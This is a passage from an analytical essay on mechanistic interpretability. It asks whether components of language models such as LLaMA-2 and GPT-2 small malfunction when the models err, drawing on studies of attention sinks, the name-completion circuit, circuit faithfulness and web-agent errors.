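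Evidence from ordinary text is mixed. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that full stops and line breaks also acquire very large activations, by a route similar to the first token's. If the detector's function were to find the first token, models would make this kind of mistake on nearly every page of text, which seems to count against that interpretation. However, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which sinks away from the start harmed reasoning and suppressing them helped, so perhaps these are mistakes after all.

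The attention pattern alone cannot show what a sink does. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues found two kinds of sink in image models that look the same on a map of attention weights (*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, 2026). One kind has a value vector close to zero and lets a head do nothing. The other has a value vector of normal length and sends the same information to many parts of the image.

The experiments with the apostrophe head and the changed word show something useful that sinks do, so they are better evidence of a function than how widespread sinks are. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks must be important for processing text because they are widespread and gradient descent produces them without anyone building them in. But a trait can also be widespread because it is an unavoidable side effect, and results from the models that Gu and colleagues trained suggest that sinks are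 at least partly a side effect of making the attention weights sum to one.

### Is a false positive a malfunction?

Suppose the layer's function is to mark the first token. Marking the five-hundredth "poem" is then a false positive, but the layer is undamaged, like the healthy frog's detector. Its weights are unchanged after a long run of "poem", and it still marks the first token of the next text.

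The layer misfires because a Normal condition is missing. An unmixed average was a reliable sign of the first position only because ordinary text rarely contains hundreds of copies of one word in a row. LLaMA's training text is not public, so it is hard to say how rare such runs are in it.

Some detectors give false positives by design. The makers of a smoke alarm may have accepted that steam from a shower will sometimes set it off, in order to avoid missing fires. If long runs of repeated words were almost absent from the training text, the detector's response to them had almost no effect on the training error. We could not then defend the false positives as a tradeoff for better detection, or describe them as errors that training selected against but failed to remove.

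If the layer's function is instead to provide a place for spare attention, it may still be performing that function when it marks hundreds of repeats, but with a harmful side effect. Floridi and colleagues would call this a misfunction rather than a dysfunction, provided that similar software avoids the side effect.

### What a successful repair shows

Yona and colleagues' repair changes the activity of one neuron in LLaMA-2, the sink neuron. When the model reads a prompt, the repair records this neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally low, and writes that value at every later token. The first token keeps its large activation, but no other token can acquire one.

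In Yona and colleagues' examples, the patch reduces the drift into unrelated text. They also tested three patched models, leaving out Llama-3, on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 percentage points, and LLaMA-1's by between −1.83 and +0.26. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by between 0.48 and 1.11 points. They consider these changes negligible. The changes are small, but Mistral's consistent losses suggest that the patch makes the model slightly worse.

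In Dennett's terms, the patch is closer to a redesign than a repair. It supplies information that the first layer lacks, namely which token is actually first. Reloading the stored weights of a corrupted network returns it to an earlier state, whereas LLaMA-2 was never able to tell a long run of repeated tokens from a first token. So although the patch improves the model's behavior and has few drawbacks, this doesn't show that something was broken.

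Preventing a failure by changing one part of a system does not show that the part was broken. Developers could also prevent this failure by rejecting prompts with long runs of a repeated word, or perhaps by training a model with a separate vector for each position, as in GPT-2. If every remedy identified a broken part, the sink neuron, the handling of prompts and the encoding of position would all be broken.

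Two training experiments further weaken the inference. Li and colleagues added a rescaling step that suppresses sinks to the attention layers, and their networks learned faster. Peng and colleagues instead changed the training so that the first-token sink formed earlier, and their networks also improved. If any change that improves a network showed that the original was faulty, ordinary transformers would be faulty both for having sinks and for forming them slowly. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists several other ways to reduce sinks that researchers propose as better designs, including gates that let a head output nothing.

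However, the patch is good evidence that the sink neuron's response to repeated words contributes to the drift. It also suggests that developers can remove this response without losing much else. The patch doesn't change the first layer, which still produces nearly the same output for a long run of a repeated word as for a single word, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind remain vulnerable to repetition.

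LLaMA-2 misfunctions in Floridi and colleagues' loose sense because it has a side effect that the patched model, a very similar program, avoids. But if the similar program must actually exist, LLaMA-2 began to misfunction when Yona and colleagues wrote the patch, although none of its weights had changed.

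## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 on altered prompts

Yona and colleagues used knowledge of how LLaMA-2's first layer works to find new inputs on which it fails. But a description of a circuit's steps can also predict a failure that mostly does not happen. The best-studied example is a circuit that helps GPT-2 small complete a sentence with the right person's name. GPT-2 small is an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

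### How the circuit completes a sentence

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates, filled with common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model's score for the recipient's name (Mary) exceeded its score for the giver's (John) by an average of 3.56, a margin that makes the recipient's name about 35 (e^3.56) times as probable. The model preferred the recipient 99.3% of the time.

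That figure compares only the two names, and some other word could still be more probable than either. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it requires the right name to be more probable than every other word.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows a three-step algorithm. It finds all the names (Mary, John, John), removes every name that occurs more than once (John), and outputs the one that remains (Mary). Three groups of attention heads perform most of this computation.

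1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". They write a signal into the stream of the second "John" that this name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the last word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal. They pass it to the queries of the name-mover heads.
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", copy whichever name they attend to. The signal steers them away from both occurrences of "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

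The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and one of the smaller groups is made up of induction heads. At the second "John", these heads attend as usual to the word that followed the first "John" ("went"), but later heads use their output as a further sign that "John" has occurred before. On Cummins's account, the same head therefore has one function in continuing patterns and another in choosing names.

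To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it by replacing each output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name recurs. The circuit's 26 heads alone kept 87% of the model's margin.

They also examined what the S-inhibition heads pass on, by patching in those heads' outputs from altered sentences. The signal has two parts, one for the position to avoid and one for the name to avoid. The margin was roughly

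2.31*p* + 0.99*t*,

where *p* is 1 if the position part points to "John" and −1 if it points to "Mary". Similarly, *t* is 1 for "John", −1 for "Mary" and 0 for an unrelated name. If both parts point to "Mary", the formula gives −3.30 (the measured value was −3.16), and the model answers "John". "Remove every repeated name" is therefore a simplified summary of a process that mostly steers attention away from a position.

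### Prompts for which the algorithm has no answer

The algorithm relies on the giver's name being the only one that is repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives anything. Both names then appear twice, so the second step removes both. As a control, they inserted a sentence about John instead.

| Prompt | Prediction from "names the recipient" | Prediction from "removes repeated names" | How often GPT-2 small preferred "Mary" to "John" |
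|---|---|---|---|
| No extra sentence | Mary | Mary | 99.3% |
| Extra sentence about John | Mary | Mary | 99.6% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | Mary | none | 76.6% |

The algorithm correctly predicted which extra sentence would increase errors. Errors became about 33 times as common when the sentence was about Mary and slightly rarer when it was about John. The description "names the recipient" gives no reason to expect this difference. Even so, the model was right in more than three quarters of the cases where the algorithm gives no answer. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

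In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran similar prompts through both the full model and the isolated circuit. They inserted "Mary was happy" in one variant, and both "Mary was happy" and "Mary sat on a bench" in another. They used 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompt | Average margin, full model | Average margin, isolated circuit |
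|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Recipient named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Recipient named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

They report that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time when the recipient's name occurs twice. They may have calculated this figure by converting the average margin into a probability, since 1/(1 + e^−2.12) is about 0.89, rather than by counting right answers. The same conversion gives 77% when the name occurs three times and 97% on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues counted 99.3% on ordinary prompts, so the converted percentages are only approximate.

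The algorithm gives no answer on these prompts, rather than a wrong one, just as the invented digit comparison gives none on 9 and 95. If the model then had to guess, we would expect a margin near zero. For the prompts that name Mary three times, Nainani and colleagues assume that the algorithm suppresses the most frequent name, which would make "John" the answer. As Wang and colleagues word it, the algorithm removes every repeated name, so it gives no answer here either. On both readings, the model does better than its supposed algorithm allows.

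### S2 hacking

The isolated circuit does even better than the full model. When Mary's name occurs three times, the circuit's margin is more than twice the full model's, although the circuit is supposed to carry out the algorithm.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In ordinary prompts, only the giver's name is repeated, so connections that carry information from other words to the duplicate-token heads make little difference, and Wang and colleagues left them out of the circuit. To run the circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it. On the new prompts, this removes the information that "Mary" is repeated too. The duplicate-token heads then signal only the second "John", the S-inhibition heads suppress "John", and the name-mover heads copy "Mary".

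Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second occurrence of the subject. The name at S2 is the giver's, which is always the wrong answer, so the ablation in effect supplies the right one. The effect is clearest in S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, this head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention. Nainani and colleagues stress that S2 hacking is a by-product of the ablation and that the full model does not solve the prompts this way.

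Nainani and colleagues repeated the search for important heads on the new prompts to find out how the full model solves them. The same 26 heads were enough, but the circuit needed 10 more connections from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third. Adding the first 10 lowered the circuit's margin from 2.72 to 1.62, as expected if those connections carry the information that "Mary" has recurred. The enlarged circuits reach a little under 80% of the full model's margin. Some overlap with the old circuit was inevitable because the enlarged circuits were built by extending it, but the researchers also tested every head in the model for the name-moving and inhibiting roles and found no important new ones.

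Two other S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which probably helps explain why the model still tends to answer "Mary". The model also does better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues link this to a previous-token head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first. This is puzzling because previous-token heads help the circuit detect repeats, so extra attention to "Mary" should make the model suppress that name more. The researchers leave a more detailed study of how the model chooses between the repeated names to later work.

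### A bad description or a bad kind of description?

On these prompts, the circuit's purpose is a better guide to the model's output than its steps are. Wang and colleagues describe the task as predicting the name "that isn't the subject of the last clause", which gives "Mary" every time and is usually right. Someone relying on the three steps would have expected the model to fail.

However, the three steps are inaccurate because they describe removal as all or nothing, whereas the heads only raise and lower scores. If some S-inhibition heads divide their attention between the two repeated names and others favour the giver, the margin should shrink but stay positive, which is what happened. The purpose-based description cannot explain the smaller margin.

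A weakness of this defence is that Nainani and colleagues worked out the finer description after seeing the results, and nobody had predicted a margin of 2.12. If a defender can answer every wrong prediction by describing the calculation in finer steps, the description eventually becomes a complete trace, which predicts nothing. The finer description therefore needs its own test. For example, it suggests that ablating the two S-inhibition heads that favour the giver should do more harm when both names recur than on ordinary prompts.

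Results from a later study are further evidence against the three steps. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on name-completion prompts with distracting clauses. In one example, Jennifer's name appears twice and Nicholas's three times before the model has to name the person Nicholas gave a snack to. The three steps would remove both names because both are repeated, but the full model was right on 98% of such prompts. On a harder set, whose published example also repeats both names, it was right on 79%.

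A looser rule, "suppress the name that occurs most often", gives the right answer in both of those examples. But it gives the wrong answer when Mary's name occurs three times and John's twice, because the full model still prefers "Mary" on average. So neither version fits all the results. The evidence discredits this description and shows that a short list of steps can be less reliable than a statement of purpose, though it does not show that a better list would also fail.

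Prompts of this kind were probably not new to GPT-2. Stories often name two people more than once, so its training text almost certainly contained many similar passages. The prompts do differ from the sentences Wang and colleagues used to derive their description of the circuit, in which only one name recurs.

### Whether different inputs use different circuits

Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 uses the same heads on altered prompts. Other researchers have found different circuits when they searched with different inputs. The model may use different mechanisms for different inputs, or the search may find different parts of one mechanism.

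In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the sixth. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, with the bands ranging from rarer to more common words in the models' training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands, sampling each word in proportion to its frequency.

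Bayat Makou and colleagues found the circuits with an automated search. For each connection, the search replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the second copy of the five words. If the model's output hardly changes, the search discards that connection. They ran it on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, using three samples of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

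The circuits differed slightly by band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. This difference is statistically reliable, but it is about as large as the variation between repeated searches on the same data.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the connections common to all five conditions and adding those found in only one. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the other bands. Connections that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. They also moved internal states from prompts in one band to prompts in another. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the transferred state at least 94% of the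 time. The researchers call the misleading difference between circuits "phantom specialization".

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these networks, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference.

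Their results are good evidence that finding a different circuit does not always mean the model uses a different mechanism. They are weaker evidence about failures, because the four larger models were right at least 92.9% of the time in each of the four bands. Only the smallest model failed often, and its results were the least clear. It was right on 30% of prompts in the rarest band and 67% in the most common. The researchers also did not look for specialisation inside individual components.

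Whether two inputs use the same circuit also depends on whether researchers compare components or connections. Nainani and colleagues' circuits for ordinary and altered prompts contain the same attention heads, but the ordinary circuit has only 92% of the connections needed when Mary's name occurs twice, and 85% of those needed when it occurs three times. Such differences can greatly affect accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with only the connections common to all conditions in the largest Pythia model. Restoring every other outgoing connection of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

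### Circuits selected for stability

One response to this variation is to keep only the parts of a circuit that the search finds reliably. Anani and colleagues start with a set of examples, delete many of them at random and run the search on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times. A component or connection enters the "certified" circuit only if the search selects it in more than a fraction *τ* of the runs, by a margin large enough to rule out chance. Its place is then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, even if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

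*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *d*⌋

examples, where *d* is the probability of deleting each one and the brackets mean rounding down. For the name-completion prompts with distracting clauses, *τ* was 0.85 and *d* was 0.95, so *r* is 8. The full set had 100 examples, and a typical run used only about five.

| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with distracting clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, accuracy | 100% | 98% |
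| Uncertified circuit, accuracy | 100% | 99% |
| Uncertified circuit, share of connections kept | 30% | 80% |
| Certified circuit, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Certified circuit, share of connections kept | 13% | 49% |

On ordinary prompts, certification more than halves the size of the circuit without reducing its accuracy. Anani and colleagues used ordinary prompts to find all the circuits, but both certified and uncertified circuits needed far more connections to reach their best accuracy on the altered prompts. The small circuit that does best on ordinary prompts therefore seems to leave out connections that help on altered ones. These sizes are the ones at which accuracy peaked, so a smaller circuit might have done nearly as well.

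The guarantee covers small changes to the set of examples, but not a switch to a new kind of prompt. Anani and colleagues repeated the search on altered data, but they report those results only for image models. In those models, certified circuits usually changed less than uncertified ones. Both kinds of circuit varied widely on one set of images, which showed objects from categories the models had not learned.

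On the harder name-completion prompts, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time and the full model 79%. Anani and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one if the aim is to isolate the parts that help with the task. But it is a defect for explaining the model's errors, as it was in S2 hacking, because a circuit that succeeds where the model fails must lack something that contributes to the failure.

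In their image results for digital watches, the neurons that certification dropped responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. Removing these neurons made the circuit more accurate. But if the full model mistakes a bare wrist for a watch, the neurons responsible may be among those removed.

### Which part has failed?

Suppose GPT-2 outputs "John" after a prompt in which both names recur. The duplicate-token heads have correctly signalled that both names occurred before. Head 8.6 has divided its attention between the two repeats, and the name-mover heads have copied what they attended to. As far as the experiments show, each head is doing what it does in an ordinary sentence, and the error comes from how their contributions add up. Head 8.6 could count as malfunctioning if its function is to suppress the giver's name, but not if it is to suppress repeated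 names.

A broken head does not necessarily cause an error either. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three main name-mover heads, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that these backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If so, the backups could have a selected-effects function, since they would have lowered the error whenever dropout disabled the main heads. They would not be failing when they contribute little on an ordinary prompt.

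To say instead that the whole circuit malfunctions, one would first have to identify the circuit. A doctor can locate a patient's heart before asking whether it pumps, but a copying circuit is harder to locate. In the largest Pythia model, three searches on the same band found circuits that shared only 21% to 27% of their connections, yet worked equally well on one another's test prompts. If the model then failed to copy a word, these results would not determine which of the three circuits had failed.

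Researchers could define the circuit as the connections that most searches find. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered practically all of the full circuits' accuracy. This definition is more definite, but it relies on prompts that the model mostly completes correctly, so the circuit may not include whatever causes an error. Researchers could instead treat the whole network as the item that fails. It is then clear what has failed, but the standard for failure comes from the developers' purposes, and no component has malfunctioned.

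The difficulty is greatest when two inputs use different mechanisms, as in the small networks with two rules. Suppose such a network gives its memorised answer when it should have copied from the prompt. The memorising components have worked as they did in training, and the copying components may be intact but have too little influence on the output. The network has followed the wrong rule, and it may have no separate component whose function was to choose between the two rules.

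## Circuits that reproduce a model's right answers but not its errors

On prompts that name both people more than once, isolated parts of GPT-2 small sometimes give the right name where the full model does not. This also happens on the ordinary prompts that researchers used to work out the name-completion circuit. GPT-2 small gets about 1% of these wrong, and the circuit alone gets most of that 1% right. A researcher who searches the circuit for a faulty component may therefore miss the cause of the errors.

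### Worst cases instead of averages

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its average faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues did with the margin between the two names. Suppose a model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 4, and a circuit's are 9 and −1. Both average 4, but the circuit gives the wrong name on the second prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) calculated the percentage of the model's margin that the name-completion circuit keeps on each prompt. The middle half of the results spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few results were in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

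In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. Besides the name-completion circuit, they tested a circuit for naming the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function, and one that continues "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. They ran each circuit on one prompt while every connection outside it carried the signal from a second prompt, a method called resample ablation. They then compared the probabilities that the model and the circuit gave to each possible next token *t*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

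Σ_t *M*(*t*) · log(*M*(*t*)/*C*(*t*)),

where *M* is the model's probability and *C* the circuit's. The divergence is zero if the two agree completely. Combining 1,000 first prompts with 1,000 second prompts gave a million comparisons for each circuit.

| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Parameter names | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later years | 2.09 | 5.31 |

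When the model is nearly certain of one word, a divergence of 14.64 means the circuit gives that word a probability below one in a million.

In the ten worst cases for name completion, the model always gave the right name. For the prompt "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the model's first choice was "Erica" and the circuit's was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst prompts mention romantic objects, such as "kiss" or "necklace". They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only when such objects appear. But four of the ten prompts mention a basketball, and the full set of prompts uses only eight objects.

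Some of the divergence comes from the second prompt. For Erica's kiss, that prompt was "Then, Mark and David went to the garden. Paul gave a drink to", which "them" would naturally complete. Seven of the ten worst cases for parameter names used the same second prompt, which contains a parameter called "file". Each time the circuit answered "file", although the first prompt contained no such name. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore repeated the name-completion test with second prompts that had the same place and object as the first. The average divergence fell to 0.59, but the largest was still 8.83. In all ten of the worst cases they list, the circuit now repeated the giver's name, and eight of the ten prompts mentioned a kiss, a necklace or a ring.

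The circuit for later years did much better. Even in the ten worst cases of the first test, its first choice matched the model's. Someone who understood the task could also have predicted which cases would be worst. Few two-digit endings are higher than 94, whereas the second prompt's year always ended in 01, which allows almost any ending.

### Agreement on right answers and on errors

In these worst cases, the model is right and the circuit is usually wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied what circuits do when the model is wrong. For each prompt they fix a list of candidate answers and treat the candidate with the highest score as the model's choice. They then calculate two percentages:

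- *Correct agreement* is how often the circuit makes the same choice as the model on prompts that the model gets right.
- *Error agreement* is how often it makes the same choice on prompts that the model gets wrong.

To count towards error agreement, the circuit has to give the model's particular wrong answer. A correct answer counts as a disagreement.

An overall match percentage would hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because errors are rare. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 name-completion prompts. A procedure that always gave the recipient's name would match the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

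Zhang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and circuits found by three automated searches. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that hardly affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains a gate on every connection. In all three searches, the target was the model's output, whether right or wrong. The results below are for mean ablation, the averaging method that Wang and colleagues used.

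| Name-completion circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two candidate names, guessing at random would match about half of the model's errors. All four circuits match fewer than that, so they usually give the right name when the model gives the wrong one. Wang and colleagues' circuit looks excellent by the usual standard, since in this test it kept about 96% of the model's average margin, measured from a baseline with everything ablated.

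### Other possible explanations

The low error agreement could come from the ablation method. Miller and colleagues warn that this choice partly determines what a circuit has to do. For example, replacing activations with their averages preserves the information that a name should come next, whereas replacing them with zeros destroys it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried resample ablation and replacement with constants they tuned to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's. Error agreement on name completion never rose above 51.4%.

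On parameter names, which the tested model gets wrong 35% of the time, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and only 65.6% of the right answers under mean ablation. A small difference between the two percentages can be a bad sign if it comes from the circuit reproducing fewer right answers. For the circuit researchers had worked out by hand, switching to resample ablation reduced the difference from 41 points to 8, mainly because the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

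Another possible explanation is that the searches included too few errors. The model got only 135 of the 13,000 name-completion prompts used in the searches wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave these errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers. Using 500 errors and 500 right answers gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on right answers. Errors were already common in a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the search examples wrong, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

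Circuits might also miss the model's errors because those errors were close calls. If the model's two best candidates have nearly equal scores, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that the model had given by nearly the same margin. If close calls were the whole explanation, circuits should reproduce the errors and the matched right answers equally often. On some of the science questions, matching removed the circuits' advantage on right answers. One Llama circuit's agreement with the model on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% on the matched examples, below its 54.9% agreement on errors.

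On name completion, close calls explain much less of the circuits' shortfall on errors. Wang and colleagues' circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers but only 14.8% of the matched errors, and the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 81.9% and 42.4%, respectively. The shortfall is therefore well established for name completion, but for some other tasks it may show only that small circuits are unreliable when the model is nearly undecided.

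### Restoring what the circuit left out

To find out what Wang and colleagues' circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues extended it. The circuit keeps the output of each of its 26 heads only at a particular position, such as the second occurrence of the giver's name. Zhang and colleagues could add any of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at 25 kinds of position, which gave 3,574 possible additions. In each round of the search, they used gradients to find promising additions, then tested these directly. They kept those that most increased error agreement, with penalties for size and for losing more than half a percentage point of correct agreement. The search ended with 63 additions.

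On 26,000 new prompts, the original circuit reproduced 99.3% of the model's right answers and 14.2% of its 225 errors. The extended circuit reproduced 98.9% of the right answers and 75.1% of the errors, which is 106 fewer right answers and 137 more errors than the original.

A larger circuit might reproduce more errors just because it contains more of the model. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so size explains some but not most of the gain. The extension might also make the giver's name more likely on every prompt, which would reproduce some errors by chance. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to that name's score in the original circuit, large enough to lower correct agreement as much as the extension did. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

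The extension has more than three times as many head positions as the original circuit but still misses 56 of the 225 errors. On a further sample of 5,200 prompts, it lost 0.85 points of correct agreement, more than the search was meant to allow.

### How one wrong name arises

One of the recovered errors occurs on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The original circuit gives the right answer, "Sara", but GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Courtney".

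1. Some of the added heads carry information from the object, "bone", to later parts of the network.
2. This changes what the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer attention away from the giver's name, read at the second "Courtney".
3. The name-mover heads therefore receive different queries and attend more to "Courtney".
4. They copy "Courtney", as they would copy any name they attended to.

Zhang and colleagues tested these steps on all 137 recovered errors. They put only the changed part of the S-inhibition heads' output into the name-mover heads' queries in the original circuit, which then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

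They also replaced the information that the added heads carried from the object with information from the same prompt about a "snack", leaving everything else unchanged. This corrected 107 of the 137 answers. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, but not all of it. The experiment does not show which property of "bone" matters.

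A second influence starts at the recipient's name. In one example, "Vanessa" wrongly scores higher than "Katie". Five heads in the first layer change how the network represents "Katie", which changes the keys that later heads use to find her name. Name-mover heads then attend to "Katie" less, while "negative name-mover" heads, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to, attend to it more. Restoring only these changed keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

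### Where the fault lies

Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm does not involve the object, so it gives no reason to expect a difference between "bone" and "snack". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the circuit matches the model more closely for some objects than for others, and Zhang and colleagues found a route by which the object can change the answer.

It is hard to say which component failed in Courtney's case. The name-mover heads copied the name they attended to. If the S-inhibition heads' function is to steer attention away from the giver, they did not perform it, but the cause was the altered input they received. The heads that supplied the information about the object are not obviously at fault either. They may help GPT-2 predict other kinds of text, and these experiments give no evidence that training shaped them for choosing between names.

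The inputs were also not out of distribution in any obvious way, since these errors occurred on the standard templates. Nobody has identified a Normal condition that holds for the prompts GPT-2 gets right but not for these, so it is unclear whether any component misfired. Training may have left the errors in place because they were rare, or because the influences that caused them reduced error on other inputs.

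Components outside the task can also cause errors much more often. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven language models close brackets in code. The line "print(str(str(123", for example, needs three closing brackets, which the models treat as a single token. GPT-2 XL was always wrong on lines that needed three or four. But when Rai and colleagues strengthened the outputs of its ten most reliable heads by a factor of at most 2, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In CodeLlama, a single head favoured the right token on almost every prompt, outperforming the full model, which was right 96% of the time.

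Rai and colleagues conclude that the models contain "sound mechanisms" for the task but that "faulty mechanisms" overshadow them. Calling these mechanisms "faulty" assumes more than the evidence shows. Many of the less reliable components were accurate for only one number of brackets. A head that always favours two closing brackets is right whenever a line needs two, and it is faulty only if its function was to count. As with the patch for repeated words, the successful repair does not show where the fault lies, since in one Pythia model, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to nearly 100%.

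*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence that a model can hold the right answer and not use it. On one task, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values) recovered the right answer from the last layer in 74% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with about 2% expected from guessing.

Other errors arise in the parts of the model that perform the task. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Llama3-8B does arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a rough rule, such as responding when the first number is even. On average, prompts the model got wrong involved more of these neurons than prompts it got right, but the neurons added less to the right answer's score. These errors seem to come from weak support for the right answer, and interference from other parts of the model isn't needed to explain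 them.

But a component can also give weak support because of its input. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) studied three Llama-3 models that sometimes solved an arithmetic problem in one format, such as symbols, but failed on the same kind of problem in words or Python code. The same small set of neurons was important in all three formats. Copying these neurons' activations from a successful run into a failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. So the shared neurons had the wrong values in the failed runs, and the models were not using a separate, worse circuit for the failed format. Since a neuron's value depends on its input, the problem could have started in earlier layers.

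### Web agents that refer to missing page elements

Name completion is convenient to study because each prompt has the same few parts and the answer is one word. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied similar tools to a web agent, a language model that navigates websites by choosing actions such as clicking or typing. At each step, the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a task, a description of the page, its recent actions and a list of available actions. Of its 2,071 actions on live websites, 32.6% were not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not among the available elements. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid first step.

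A linear probe could detect many of these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, it rated the invented one more suspect about 80% of the time. Aghzal and colleagues also read the model's predictions at intermediate layers. In the failed cases, predictions in the late layers converged on words such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find", which would suit many websites but not the page at hand. They infer that the model had defaulted to a generic plan instead of using what was on the page.

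Aghzal and colleagues then added a direction from one of their probes to the model's activations to push it towards valid actions. This corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 40 invented actions, so the 85% is approximate. When they presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in the JSON data format, the same direction corrected only 58%. The direction therefore reflects the layout of the prompt as well as whatever distinguishes invented actions from valid ones.

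The researchers could not find a small set of components that caused the errors. Their best intervention, which strengthened all the attention heads in one layer and weakened three blocks of neurons, corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Amplifying a single block tenfold could make the model invent elements, but these were mostly meaningless strings of characters, unlike natural errors such as the plausible "Search". The researchers also applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to split a network's activations into separate concepts, but the features that best distinguished invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

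It was also hard to identify which part of the prompt determined the model's choice. When the model invented a "Search" element, activation patching showed that the list of actions affected its choice far more than the task description did, but didn't show which property of the list mattered. In about half of the valid actions, the agent had used the same element before and could recover its name from its own earlier actions, so corrupting the list made no difference.

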